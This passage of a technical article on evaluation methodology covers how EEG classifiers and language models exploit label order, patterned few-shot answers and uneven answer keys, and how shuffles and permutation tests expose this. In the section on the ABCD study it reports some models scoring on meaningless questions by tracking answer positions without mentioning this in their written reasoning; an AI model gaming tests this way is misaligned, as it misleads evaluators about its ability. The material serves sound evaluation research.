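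A gap between training and test data removes the resemblance between immediate neighbours, but both sets still come from the same person and the same recording, and slower changes can last longer than the gap. Xu and colleagues cite research in which the strength of some brain rhythms remained correlated for at least several hundred seconds. Leaving five minutes on each side of a one-minute test period would discard ten minutes per fold, a sixth of an hour-long session.

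Subject-wise splits test the classifier on people it has never seen, which rules out copying from the same recording. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 30 people, 20 EEG-like epochs from each, and one label per person. Accuracy was 97% when the epochs were shuffled and 26 points lower when each person was held out in turn. Because each person had only one label, as with a medical diagnosis, a classifier trained on shuffled epochs could get the label by recognising the person.

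Testing on new people makes the task harder, because brain signals differ between people. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Workload Classification*, Booth, Mehmood and Zeinali (2026) trained classifiers to predict the difficulty of mental arithmetic. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, was 0.382 when they trained and tested on the same person and 0.269 when they tested on new people. Chance averaged roughly 0.2 across the five versions of the task.

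They then cut each six-second trial into three overlapping windows. This raised accuracy within one person to 0.466, and from 0.321 to 0.409 when they pooled everybody's windows and split them at random. On new people it fell slightly, to 0.264. The gains probably arose because windows sharing part of their signal fell on both sides of the split. If denser sampling had helped the classifiers learn, accuracy on new people should have risen too. The best classifier also changed in 27 of the 60 combinations of task version, signal and split.

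### When each class has only one block

None of these splits works if a person does each condition only once, in a single stretch. Suppose somebody does ten minutes of easy work and then ten minutes of hard work. Holding out the easy block leaves only hard examples to train on, so the classifier answers "hard" every time and scores 0%. If part of each block is held out instead, with or without a gap, the label still matches the period of recording.

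Xu and colleagues had this problem when they copied the design with recordings from watermelons, using 40 picture classes, each in its own block. The network scored 88.8%, where chance was 2.5%, and no block-wise test was possible. When they left six randomly chosen classes out of training, the network assigned 79% of the epochs from those classes to a class "shown" just before or after, so it had learned the time of recording.

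Testing on new people helps only if the order of conditions varies between them. If everybody did the easy work first, the classifier could still use signs of tiredness. Even with varied orders, each person in the training set did the easy and hard work at different times, so the classifier may learn changes over time instead of workload and then fail on new people.

One of the n-back data sets comes close to this design. On each of three days, people did all three runs of one level in a row before moving to another. Schroeder and colleagues got accuracies 10.1 points higher on average with a single day's data than with all three days', even when they held out whole runs. Some of the difference may arise because classifiers transfer poorly from one week to the next. But the single-day classifiers had only a third as much data, and FBCSP, the method most prone to inflation, again had the highest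 measured accuracy.

The experimenter can prevent this by changing conditions often. In another of the n-back data sets, the level changed every 40 seconds. Schroeder and colleagues compared the easiest level with the hardest, training on the first block only, and accuracy was highest on that data set of the three, so frequent changes need not make the levels harder to tell apart. The comparison may also have been easier there because the easiest level only required people to spot one particular digit, with nothing to keep in memory.

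## Language models given prompts with patterned answers

The classifiers in the brain-recording studies learned the order of an experiment during training. A language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, can pick up an order at test time, because the text it receives then often contains earlier questions and their answers.

Patterned answers can appear in few-shot prompts, where the user writes out a few solved examples followed by a new question instead of training the model on the task. A prompt might contain eight film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a ninth for the model to label. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model adapts to the examples without any change to its internal settings.

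Unlike a classifier without memory, whose answer f(x) depends only on the item x, a language model with K solved examples in its prompt computes

f(x; x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_K, y_K),

where y₁ to y_K are the example answers in the order in which the user wrote them. The model can therefore use any rule that works on the answers alone, such as repeating the last one, alternating or counting up. If every test question has its own separate prompt, the order of the test questions still makes no difference, but the order of the examples inside a prompt can.

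### Continuing the series or doing the sum

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the example answers in a prompt form a pattern. Their illustration is a prompt with three solved problems, 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, followed by 68 − 60. The answers run 1, 2, 3, so a model that continues the series outputs 4, while a model that does the subtraction outputs 8.

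They built eight sets of questions on this principle. In four, every example has the same answer, and in the other four, the answers follow a sequence. The test question always breaks the pattern. The table shows six of the eight sets.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Example answers | Test question | Answer from the pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 4 | 83 every time | 89 = 73 + a; what is a? | 83 | 16 |
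| Letter counting | 4 | 2 every time | How many r's in "nontool"? | 2 | 0 |
| Code tracing | 8 | 10 every time | What is x if x = 22 and the program adds 13? | 10 | 35 |
| Number words | 10 | one, two, three … | Six minus five | eleven | one |
| Letters | 10 | A, B, C … | Third letter of "BLANK" | K | A |
| Sums | 32 | 1, 2, 3 … | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |

Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the two answers. A model with no preference between them would score about 50%, and a score near 0% means the model followed the pattern almost every time.

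The tests used OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish copies saved at many points during training. The version with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) stayed near 0% on letter counting throughout its training. The 32-billion version did the task more often when given the same prompts, but its accuracy could suddenly fall to zero. On the sums, it scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The drop and recovery took place within about 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of the text it had processed by then.

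A developer who watched only ordinary benchmarks would have missed this, because the models' accuracy on ten common data sets with unpatterned prompts stayed steady. Wen and colleagues also ruled out simple jitter in the training as the cause of the swings. One further training step barely changed the model's answers, and averaging five saved copies of the model reduced the swings but didn't remove them. They think that the model has limited space for general and shallow methods, and that the most recent training text determines which kind it uses. In a small experiment, further training on text chosen to favour one kind of method did shift the model steadily towards it.

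The same saved copy of a model often behaved differently across tasks, so a model that resists a pattern in one kind of question may still follow it in another. Larger models were more consistent, but Wen and colleagues tested only open models.

### When the pattern gives the right answer

The scores are informative only because the pattern and the correct answer disagree in all of these tasks. If the last sum had been 68 − 64, continuing the series and doing the subtraction would both have given 4. A model that continued the series without doing any arithmetic would have scored 100% on such questions, and so would the copy that scored 0% in the real test.

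Developers can accidentally create this situation by using the rows just before a test item as its examples. Suppose a file holds 500 rows with label 0 followed by 500 with label 1, and each prompt contains the eight preceding rows. A model that repeats the last answer is right on 991 of the 992 rows that have eight rows before them. If the labels alternate, a model that continues the alternation is right on all 992.

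Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, showed how accurately models can answer when the pattern of answers is their only clue. They made 1,000 multiple-choice questions out of random words, each with four options of random words, and picked the correct option at random, so chance accuracy is 25%. Each prompt began with five solved questions of the same type. They then moved the correct option to the same position in the examples and in the test question, trying each of the four positions in turn.

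Some of the 13 open models scored above 95% on these meaningless questions, and none averaged below 40%. Models such as GPT-OSS referred to the earlier answers in their written reasoning, so a reader could see the shortcut. Others, such as Qwen3-8B, consistently scored above 50% without mentioning the earlier answers.

Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters A to D with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option. The models' median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 points. Several came close to 25%, but some stayed near 50%, probably because the dashes hide an option's letter but not its place in the list.

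### How the order of the labels shifts the answer

The order of the examples in a prompt can also influence a model when it has no connection with the correct answer. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) asked language models to recognise illegal advertising in social-media posts and search results. When the prompt held 32 or more examples, grouping them by class gave lower accuracy than mixing them. The model also favoured the label nearest the question. It flagged many more harmless texts when the illicit examples came last, and fewer when the harmless examples came last.

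They also measured how much the F1 score varied when they only reshuffled the same examples. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are illicit with the share of illicit texts that the model flags. In the two-class task, its standard deviation was 0.048 with eight examples and 0.006 with 64. Wu and colleagues conclude that developers who use many examples can ignore their order. That advice holds only for shuffled prompts. A random shuffle of 32 examples, 16 from each class, puts each class in a single run about once in 300 million attempts, so reshuffling almost certainly never produced the harmful clustered orders.

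In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) compared four orders of the same examples: alternating, grouped by label, in blocks of three, and random. They tested two ordinary language models and three diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps. All five have 8 or 9 billion parameters. They also varied the label words, in one version labelling favourable film reviews "ancient" and unfavourable ones "modern".

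With alternating examples, three of the five models answered "ancient" for at least 93% of the reviews. With the examples grouped, all five models answered "modern" for most reviews and "ancient" for at most 17%. The order made no such difference when the labels were "circle" and "square". The models answered "circle" at least 80% of the time in 170 of 172 tests, and most of the models favored "circle" even when given no examples.

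These order effects did not inflate the models' accuracy. Guo and Yuan put the same examples before each of 200 test items, 100 from each class, so a model that relies only on the example labels gives the same answer every time and scores 50%. A model that guesses at random also scores about 50%, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. To find the problem, an evaluator has to count how often the model gives each label.

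The number of examples also matters, because an alternating prompt that starts with a positive example ends with a negative one if the number is even. If it is odd, the prompt ends with a positive example and contains one more positive than negative. Llama-3, one of the ordinary models, answered "true" 79–91% of the time after an even number of alternating true and false examples (ten or more), and 28–44% of the time after an odd number. It therefore tended not to repeat the last label, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues had found. A preference for the more common label can't explain this either, since the odd prompts contain more "true" than "false".

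Guo and Yuan leave the cause open. A model that continues the alternation would produce an effect in this direction, because "true" comes next after true, false, true, false. The effect also disappeared with grouped prompts, which have no alternation to continue, although Guo and Yuan checked this in only two of the diffusion models.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) suggests another reason why the lean can go either way. Gao and Gao examined three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using prompts that paired sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". They traced the models' answers to particular attention heads, which are components that gather information from earlier in the text.

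In Qwen3-4B, about 90 "reader" heads attend to the example labels and copy the ones whose sentences belong to the same class as the new sentence. This is the intended behaviour, but the readers also favour labels near the end of the prompt. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, make the model less likely to predict whichever label came last. With six examples the brakes bias the model away from the last label, and with twelve they roughly cancel the readers' bias.

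Gao and Gao measured the model's preference for the correct label in nats, where each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Disabling 24 brakes increased the average preference by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while disabling 24 random heads added 0.22. But without the brakes, the model favoured whichever label came last. Rearranging the examples also affected the intact model, shifting its preference by more than one nat on half of the prompts, although the average did not change. If other models have the same opposing parts in different proportions, some would lean towards the last label and others away from it, as Wu and Guo and their colleagues found in their studies.

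### The label that is missing from a balanced prompt

Developers who balance the classes in their examples can reveal the answer if the test question comes from the same balanced set. Suppose a developer has eight reviews, four of each class, and shows the model seven of them with their labels before asking about the eighth. The seven contain four of one label and three of the other, and the eighth review always has the rarer label. This arises naturally when a developer has few labelled items and tests the model on each in turn, using the rest as examples.

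The table gives the accuracy of three rules that ignore the reviews. Each prompt contains seven examples in random order.

| How the developer chooses the question | Rarer label in the prompt | Opposite of the last label | Commoner label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one left over from eight items, four of each class | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| At random from the other 93 of 100 items, 50 of each class | 51.1% | 50.5% | 48.9% |
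| Independently of the examples, with even odds | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first design, a model that favours the label it has seen most often scores 0%, as in the cross-validation example with alternating labels. A model with strong brakes gains seven points without counting anything. The third design is safe even if the examples are balanced, because the examples contain no information about the question. If a single conversation runs through a whole balanced test and reveals each answer, the model is in the same position as the card counters, and the guess-rate formula for two treatments gives the size of its advantage.

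### Answer keys with a favourite letter

In a multiple-choice test, the letters of the correct options form a second sequence of labels. Guessing uniformly at random among k options is right 1/k of the time on average. If one letter is correct more often than the others, always choosing it does better.

Language models now write many such tests, and they spread the correct answers unevenly. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write four-option questions on school subjects and news articles, and five models write questions about pictures. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A in the school and picture questions, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models underused D.

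Tang and colleagues measure the unevenness by adding up the absolute differences between each letter's share of correct answers and 25%. The sum was 0.66 for the school questions written by Gemini 3 Pro, so the letters above 25% exceeded it by a combined 33 percentage points. If only B and C were above 25%, together they were the correct answer to 83% of the questions, and always choosing the more common of the two would score at least 41.5%.

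The history questions written by Llama-3.2-3B had a sum of 1.11, so the total shortfall is 55.5 points. No letter can fall short by more than 25 points, so three letters must be below their fair share. The fourth is therefore the correct answer to 25 + 55.5 = 80.5% of the questions, and someone who knew no history could get about four in five right by always choosing it.

When Tang and colleagues told the models to balance the answer key, the correct answers were spread more evenly across the options. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner then showed almost no bias on the news questions, but smaller models still did poorly. Using a program to shuffle the options after the model has written them is more reliable.

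People also write uneven answer keys. Some questions in Vietnam's national school-leaving exam ask candidates to mark four statements as true or false, which allows 16 answer patterns. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) reports that the most common pattern is correct for 14.5% of these questions, compared with 6.25% in a balanced key.

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such weaknesses in 115 multiple-choice benchmarks for models that answer questions about videos. One attack always chose the most common answer position, and another gave a language model the options without the question or the video. The better of the two beat chance significantly on 78 benchmarks, by as much as 63 points. On 17, it came within five points of a model given the video. These results don't separate the effect of answer position from that of the options' wording. Benchmarks from 2025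 and 2026 were no more likely to be among those 17 (13 of 89) than older ones (4 of 26), so the growing use of machine-written questions has not made the weakness visibly more common.

### How a model profits from an uneven key

A model that sees one question at a time cannot tally the key during the test. It can still profit from an uneven key if it trained on questions from the same source, or if its own habits happen to match. Suppose a model has no idea of the answer and picks letter j with probability q_j, while letter j is correct in a share c_j of the questions. Its expected accuracy is

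q_A c_A + q_B c_B + q_C c_C + q_D c_D.

Suppose the model's answers and the key both have shares of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% for A, B, C and D. The model then scores 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 34% from its letter shares alone. If the key's shares are instead 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, the same model scores 16%. If the key uses each letter equally often, every c_j is 1/4 and the model scores 25% whatever its own shares are.

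Shuffling the options balances the answer key on average, which is why many benchmarks now do it. *PhageBench* (2026), a test on the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, shuffles the options of every question, and each letter is correct about a quarter of the time. According to the paper, this eliminates position bias, but shuffling only keeps the bias from raising scores on average. A model that prefers D will still choose D when it is unsure.

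*EpiBench* (2026), a test about antibody drugs, uses a balanced answer key and reports accuracy separately for each position of the correct answer. That would reveal a preference for certain positions, although the figures combine nine models, so opposite preferences could cancel out.

### Separating the key, the model's preference and memory

An uneven answer key can be mistaken for bias in the model. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out that if some letters are correct more often than others, even an unbiased model will choose those letters more often. It recommends asking each question several times, reordering the options so that each appears in every position equally often.

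*PageRecall* (2026) reports that a question-answering system got 84% of 50 questions right and chose D 22 times, whereas an even answer key would contain 12 or 13 Ds. The paper treats this as a preference for the last option. However, the system made only eight mistakes, so at least 14 of its 22 Ds were correct. It probably did prefer D, but the count of 22 overstates that preference if the key contained more than 14 Ds.

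The designers then had the system answer each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and take a majority vote. This raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.2% on a separate set of questions, a gain that came from only two changed answers.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gives a cleaner test, which it applies to legal questions with the question text removed. The evaluator puts the correct option in each of the four positions in turn and measures the accuracy each time. If the model chooses position j with probability q_j whatever the options contain, its accuracy with the correct option there is q_j, so the four accuracies add up to 1. A sum that exceeds 1 by more than chance variation shows that the model is using the wording of the options. Nova Pro chose certain positions more often, and its sum was 1.085, too close to 1 to distinguish from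 guessing. GPT-5.6 scored close to 50% wherever the correct option was, a sum of about 2, so it could often identify the correct answer from the options alone.

Memorization is harder to detect. A model's training data may have included the benchmark and its answers. If the model learned only that the answer to a certain question is C, shuffling the options will lower its accuracy, even if the answer key uses each letter equally often. If it learned the text of the correct option, shuffling will not affect its accuracy.

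| Source of the extra points | Effect of shuffling the options | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven key | Always choosing one letter falls to 1/k | Count the letters in the key |
| Model's own preference for a position | Model keeps choosing that position | Compare accuracy with the correct option in each position |
| Memory of the letter | Accuracy falls | See whether wrong answers match the old letters |
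| Memory of the option's text | None | Use questions written after the model's training |

A system can be fitted to the answer letters even when each letter is correct about equally often. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. Among the ten-option questions, each letter is correct between 9.3% and 10.6% of the time. The paper used a search procedure to find new ways of running a language model's layers that would give correct answers. Many of these stopped working when the options were reordered, so they had fitted the position of the correct answer in particular questions.

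Reshuffling the answer options can change many individual answers while barely changing total accuracy. In one comparison on 12,032 questions, accuracy fell only from 42.2% to 41.9%, but 29.9% of the correct answers became wrong and 21.3% of the wrong ones became correct. Song and colleagues found similar instability in one model. Over eight orderings, its accuracy typically varied by five points, but its chosen answer changed on a median of 37% of questions.

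Nowak and colleagues also found that many models scored highest on MMLU-Pro when the options were in their published order, and that even small changes to the options' positions lowered their scores. They attribute this to a reliance on position. Memorizing the published questions could produce the same result, and their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight models on 1,037 older questions from the American law-school entrance exam, with the options in their original order and again after shuffling. None of the scores changed significantly. GPT-5 went from 98.8% to 98.7%, and a small model went from 56.7% to 57.5%. The small model's answers changed from wrong to right on 158 questions and from right to wrong on 150, which looks like chance variation rather than a preference for certain letters.

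To test for memory, Ku used 77 questions from an exam published after the training data of all eight models ended. The six larger models scored between 92% and 100%, within three points of their scores on the older questions. Each question is worth 1.3 points, so the test is too short to rule out a small contribution from memory. One of the two small models scored 53.2% on the new exam, compared with 63.2% on the older questions. Ku attributes the drop to noise, because the model's score on the new exam varied between 53% and 70% with the wording of the prompt.

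## Checks that expose an order shortcut, applied to one example

The checks that exposed the shortcuts in the earlier cases can all be tried on one small invented test. It has 200 items labelled A or B in strict alternation, so there are 100 of each and the chance level is 50%. After each answer, the evaluator reveals the correct label. The example compares three predictors. A content reader judges each item by its content and is right 60% of the time, whatever came before. The alternation and repeat-last predictors use only the previous correct label.

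Only the content reader has learned anything about the task. The table gives the expected accuracy of each predictor on the original order and on three other orders of the same 200 items.

| Order of the labels | Labels that repeat the previous one | Content reader | Alternation predictor | Repeat-last predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABAB… (original) | 0% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
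| AABB… | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Runs of 20 | 95% | 60% | 5% | 95% |

(The figures are rounded, and the first item counts as a coin toss.)

On the original order, a predictor that never looks at an item gets a perfect score and beats the content reader, the only predictor with any skill. The content reader scores the same on every order, while the other two swing from one extreme to the other, and the direction of the swing shows which rule a predictor follows. A score of 5% is as revealing as one of 95%. Someone guessing on 200 items would almost never get only ten right, so a predictor that is wrong that often must have information about the labels.

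Real models may combine skill with a rule. Suppose a model follows the alternation rule on a share w of the items and reads the content on the rest. If a share r of the labels repeat the previous one, its expected accuracy is

w × (1 − r) + (1 − w) × 0.6.

With w = 0.5, the model scores 80% on the original order, 55% on a random one and about 32% on runs of 20. Each one-point rise in r lowers accuracy by w points, so a tester can estimate w from two orders without knowing how accurately the model classifies from content. The estimate assumes that the model uses the rule equally often on both orders.

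A model that changes its rule during the test is harder to catch. For example, a predictor that follows whichever of the two rules has been right more often so far scores close to 100% on ABAB and about 95% on runs of 20. A tester who tried only those two orders would conclude that it classifies the items very well by their content. It drops to 50% on the random order, so the tester needs a random order as well as patterned ones.

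### Predictors that never see an item

In the easiest checks, the tester scores predictors that cannot do the task, without running the model.

The simplest check is a constant predictor, which gives the same answer every time. Gressmann, Király and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic supervised learning*, argue that this is the right baseline because a constant answer cannot depend on the item. They prove that, for suitable measures of error, a predictor can beat the best constant one only if items and labels are statistically dependent. In the invented test, "items" must cover everything the predictor receives, including the labels revealed earlier. A score above the constant predictor's therefore shows that the labels depend on something the model received, which may not be the content. The constant predictor exposes uneven label counts, but here it scores 50% and does not detect the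 alternation.

The alternation predictor scores 100% here and the repeat-last predictor scores 0%, which exposes the order shortcut. Running only one of them is risky. For example, the temporal kappa compares a model only with the repeat-last predictor, whose 0% score makes any model look good.

Both predictors miss the pattern in AABB, where each label depends on the previous two. The tester can catch such patterns by tallying which label follows each pair of labels. Longer patterns need far more data, because in a test of 200 items each of the 128 possible patterns of seven labels would occur fewer than twice on average. The tester should build the tally on one part of the sequence and score it on another, since regularities will appear even in coin tosses if the tallied patterns are long enough.

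A permutation test on the label sequence shows whether its order is unusual. The tester counts how often the label changes, shuffles the sequence many times and counts again. Shuffled sequences of 100 As and 100 Bs have 100 changes on average, with a standard deviation of 7. The original order has 199 changes and the runs of 20 have 9, so both stand out. The repeating AABB order has 99 and looks ordinary. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) warns that a series can have no correlation between neighbours and still not be independent. Comparing each label with the one two places back would catch AABB.

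A metadata-only predictor gets the row number, timestamp or file length, but not the content. It has to be flexible enough to find the pattern. On the original order, a classifier that can only split the list at one point scores about 50%, while one that can separate odd rows from even rows scores 100%.

They should also go through the same analysis as the real data. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from brain imaging. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. Suppose the measurements depend only on whether a trial came first or second, not on its condition. The researcher holds out one run at a time and trains a classifier on the other three.

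1. If the held-out run has A first, then B comes first in two of the three training runs.
2. The classifier learns that first trials are B and second trials are A.
3. It gets both trials in the held-out run wrong. The same happens with every run, so its accuracy is 0%.

An ordinary statistical test on reaction times with the same fault would find no difference between A and B, because they have the same average. Görgen and colleagues exposed the problem by running the classifier on the trial number instead of the brain data. It scored 0% instead of the expected 50%. Holding out one run of each kind together raised the score to 50%. Choosing the order at random in each run gives 50% only on average, and any single experiment scores 0%, 75% or 100%.

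They recommend running the full analysis on three kinds of stand-in data: variables from the experimental design, other measurements such as reaction times, and simulated noise. The design variables and the noise are available before data collection, so a researcher can find this fault in advance.

Some shortcuts can be detected only with a predictor written for the particular test. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) examined tasks in which language models classify court decisions, with labels taken from the courts' own records. The label's name often appears in the decision. A simple program that searched the opening of each text for the possible label names was right on 96% of Dutch decisions, where always giving the same answer scored 50%. On a Polish task, the program scored 66%, and none of the nine models beat it by more than seven points.

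Ovcharov then checked whether the models relied on this shortcut by replacing the label names with a blank marker and retesting the models on the same documents. Accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and task, and one model dropped from 100% to 52% on the Dutch decisions. Claude Sonnet 5 was almost unaffected, so it could classify the documents without seeing the label names. Ovcharov recommends that such benchmarks report scores for the constant predictor, the search program and the models on masked text for every task.

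### Shuffling the test and clearing the memory

To find out whether a model uses the order, the tester has to change the order or cut the model off from it.

Shuffling the 200 items lowers the alternation predictor's accuracy from 100% to 50% and raises the repeat-last predictor's from 0% to 50%. The content reader's accuracy stays at 60%. A change in either direction suggests that a classifier relies on item order.

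Clearing the memory means restarting the model before each item and withholding the earlier answers. With a language model, the tester can start a new conversation for each question. If the model updates itself during the test, the tester can restore a saved copy each time. The alternation predictor then has no previous label to use, so it scores 50% even on the original order. Shuffling breaks the pattern but keeps the memory, so running both checks shows whether the model needs memory to use the pattern.

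After a shuffle, the tester can also compare the model's answers with the previous correct label instead of the current one. The alternation predictor never matches the previous label, the repeat-last predictor always does, and the content reader does about half the time. This comparison shows which rule a model follows, even though both trivial predictors now have an accuracy of 50%.

Testing further ahead, as near-future accuracy does, would not help here. That method works when older labels gradually become less predictive, but in an alternating sequence a label from 100 places back predicts the next one perfectly.

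Shuffling the items and clearing the memory both miss a clue that stays with the item, such as a row number in the file name. Such a clue can be detected with a predictor that uses only the metadata, or with a test that has the file names removed.

A shuffle also keeps the totals at 100 As and 100 Bs, so a model that counts the revealed labels to guess whichever has more left can still average about 54%. That figure comes from the formula for guessing treatments in a balanced trial.

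### How much of a difference is luck

A content reader with a true accuracy of 60% will not get exactly 120 items right every time. For n independent items and a true accuracy p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 200 items and p = 0.5, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin is about ±7 points. Gressmann and colleagues give a version of this calculation for any measure of error, based on how much the errors vary from item to item.

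If the tester runs a model on the test in two orders and the model's mistakes vary at random between them, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about ±10 points. A drop from 60% to 52% after a shuffle could therefore be due to chance, but a drop from 100% to 50% is far too large for chance to explain. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

The ±7-point margin is valid only if errors are independent, and they often aren't when items come in blocks. Suppose the labels come in runs of 20, and a model with no ability to classify the items happens to give the same answer throughout each run, perhaps because a sensor drifts slowly. It gets each run entirely right or entirely wrong, so the 200 items amount to ten coin tosses. The margin is then about ±31 points, and the model has a 38% chance of scoring 60% or more.

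Most cases are less extreme. If the blocks contain m items and the correlation between mistakes within a block is ρ, the effective number of items is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With runs of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1 between mistakes in the same run, the 200 items give about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the margin of error is ±12 points. Correlation in the labels alone doesn't have this effect. The content reader's mistakes are independent, so its effective sample size stays at 200 even when the labels come in runs. Block-wise splits don't make the items inside a block independent.

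Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, simulated pairs of unrelated two-valued series with 300 steps each. At every step, each series had a 10% chance of jumping to a random state, so both tended to stay in the same state for several steps. Fisher's exact test, which assumes independent observations, usually concluded that the two series were related. By the usual correction for correlated data, the 300 steps were equivalent to only about 32 independent ones.

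### Why shuffling the labels misses the fault

Researchers commonly use a permutation test to check that a classifier's score is not a fluke. They keep the model's answers, shuffle the correct labels many times and score the answers against each shuffled list. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles).

*Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022) describes a free program for classifying time series that offers two versions of the label-shuffling test. The fast version scores shuffled labels against the true ones, and the slower one retrains the classifier on shuffled labels each time. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes the test as a check on whether the classifier has found a real class structure in the data.

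For answers given on the original order, shuffling the labels gives any balanced set of answers an accuracy of about 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The content reader's 60% is 2.8 standard deviations above that, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. The alternation predictor's 100% is 14 standard deviations above it, and its p-value is 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 shuffles. The permutation test therefore gives stronger support to the alternation predictor, even though it doesn't use the items at all.

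The calculation is correct. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) gives the null hypothesis as independence between the data and the labels, which a small p-value rejects. The alternation predictor's answers do depend on the labels, because it works them out from the preceding labels. The test detects this dependence without identifying the shortcut as its source. Retraining on shuffled labels has the same weakness, because the shuffle destroys the order along with any link between content and label. A one-sided test also misses the repeat-last predictor, whose score of 0% looks like simple failure.

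A restricted shuffle can measure how much a known shortcut contributes. In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues studied classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from phone recordings of people walking. The patients were mostly older than the healthy participants, and age also affects walking. The researchers shuffled the disease labels only among people of similar age and the same sex. This broke the direct link between walking and disease but kept the indirect link through age and sex.

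The classifiers' AUC was above 0.81 on the real labels and about 0.7 on the restricted shuffles, so they were partly detecting age and sex. To estimate the accuracy due to the disease alone, Chaibub Neto and colleagues took the difference between the two figures, rescaled it to the spread of ordinary shuffles and added 0.5, which gave about 0.66. The method corrects only for shortcuts that the researchers know about and have recorded in enough detail. With only two age groups instead of three or more, it missed a good part of the effect.

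A classifier can use a shortcut and still have some skill at the intended task. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) describes a permutation test for classifiers that recognise the person instead of the disease. The test detected this problem when recordings from the same person were in both the training and test sets, but not when each person's recordings were kept in one set. In one data set, the classifier recognised individuals but also detected the disease.

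A restricted shuffle doesn't work on the alternating test. The shortcut there is whether a row is odd or even, so the tester would shuffle the labels separately within the odd rows and within the even rows. But every odd row is an A and every even row a B, so each shuffle returns the original list. The alternation predictor therefore scores 100% on every shuffle and the content reader 60%, the same as their original scores. Relabelling by block, the check from the EEG dispute, needs an order in which each block contains several classes, so the tester would have to run the model again for that too.

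A model trained on shuffled labels is also a poor "no information" baseline. Gressmann and colleagues object to using its score this way because the model still receives the test items and may predict their labels well. In their example, each item is either +1 or −1, its label is always the same as the item, and two-thirds of the items are +1. A simple algorithm pairs the more common item with the more common label and the rarer item with the rarer label. Shuffling the training labels doesn't change how common each label is, so the algorithm learns the same rule and is almost always right on the test.

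The shuffled-label baseline would then be close to 100%, and the properly trained model would seem to have learned nothing. A constant predictor scores 67%, which is a fair baseline. Gressmann and colleagues call the example stylised and add that a baseline that is too high does limited harm, because it makes good models look worse than they are but doesn't make bad ones look better.

### Shifting the labels instead of shuffling them

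A circular shift preserves the runs and alternations in the labels but pairs each label with a different item. The tester moves the whole list along by some number of places, puts the labels that fall off the end back at the beginning, and scores the model's answers against the shifted list. If the original score is higher than nearly all the shifted ones, the model's answers match the labels for some reason other than a similar pattern of runs and alternations.

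Scientists use this method when both series have patterns of their own. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (Liang, Dyson and colleagues, 2025) describes how physicists shift the data from one gravitational-wave detector against the data from another to see how often the two agree by chance. In *Eccentricity Confound in EEG-Based Visual Attention Decoding from Gaze-Fixated Neural Tracking*, Yao, Salamanca González and colleagues (2026) used circular shifts to test whether a classifier could match 45-second stretches of EEG to the video a person was watching. They chose shifts because these keep the structure within each signal and destroy only the correspondence between the two.

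Circular shifts fail on the alternating test because it has only two distinct shifts. An even shift leaves the list unchanged, and an odd one swaps every A with a B. The alternation predictor scores 100% on half of the shifts and 0% on the other half, so its p-value is 0.5. The content reader scores 60% on half and 40% on the other half, so its p-value is also 0.5, which is the lowest any model can get on this test.

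| Order of the labels | Distinct shifts | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ABAB… | 2 | 0.5 |
| AABB… | 4 | 0.25 |
| Runs of 20 | 40 | 0.025 |
| Random | 200 (nearly always) | 0.005 |

*fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) describes a fast way to calculate every shift at once and gives the test's resolution as 1/L for a series of length L. This is the 0.005 in the last row, and a repeating pattern makes the resolution much coarser. The paper's version of the test counts strong disagreement the same as strong agreement, which would raise the p-value on the alternating test to 1.

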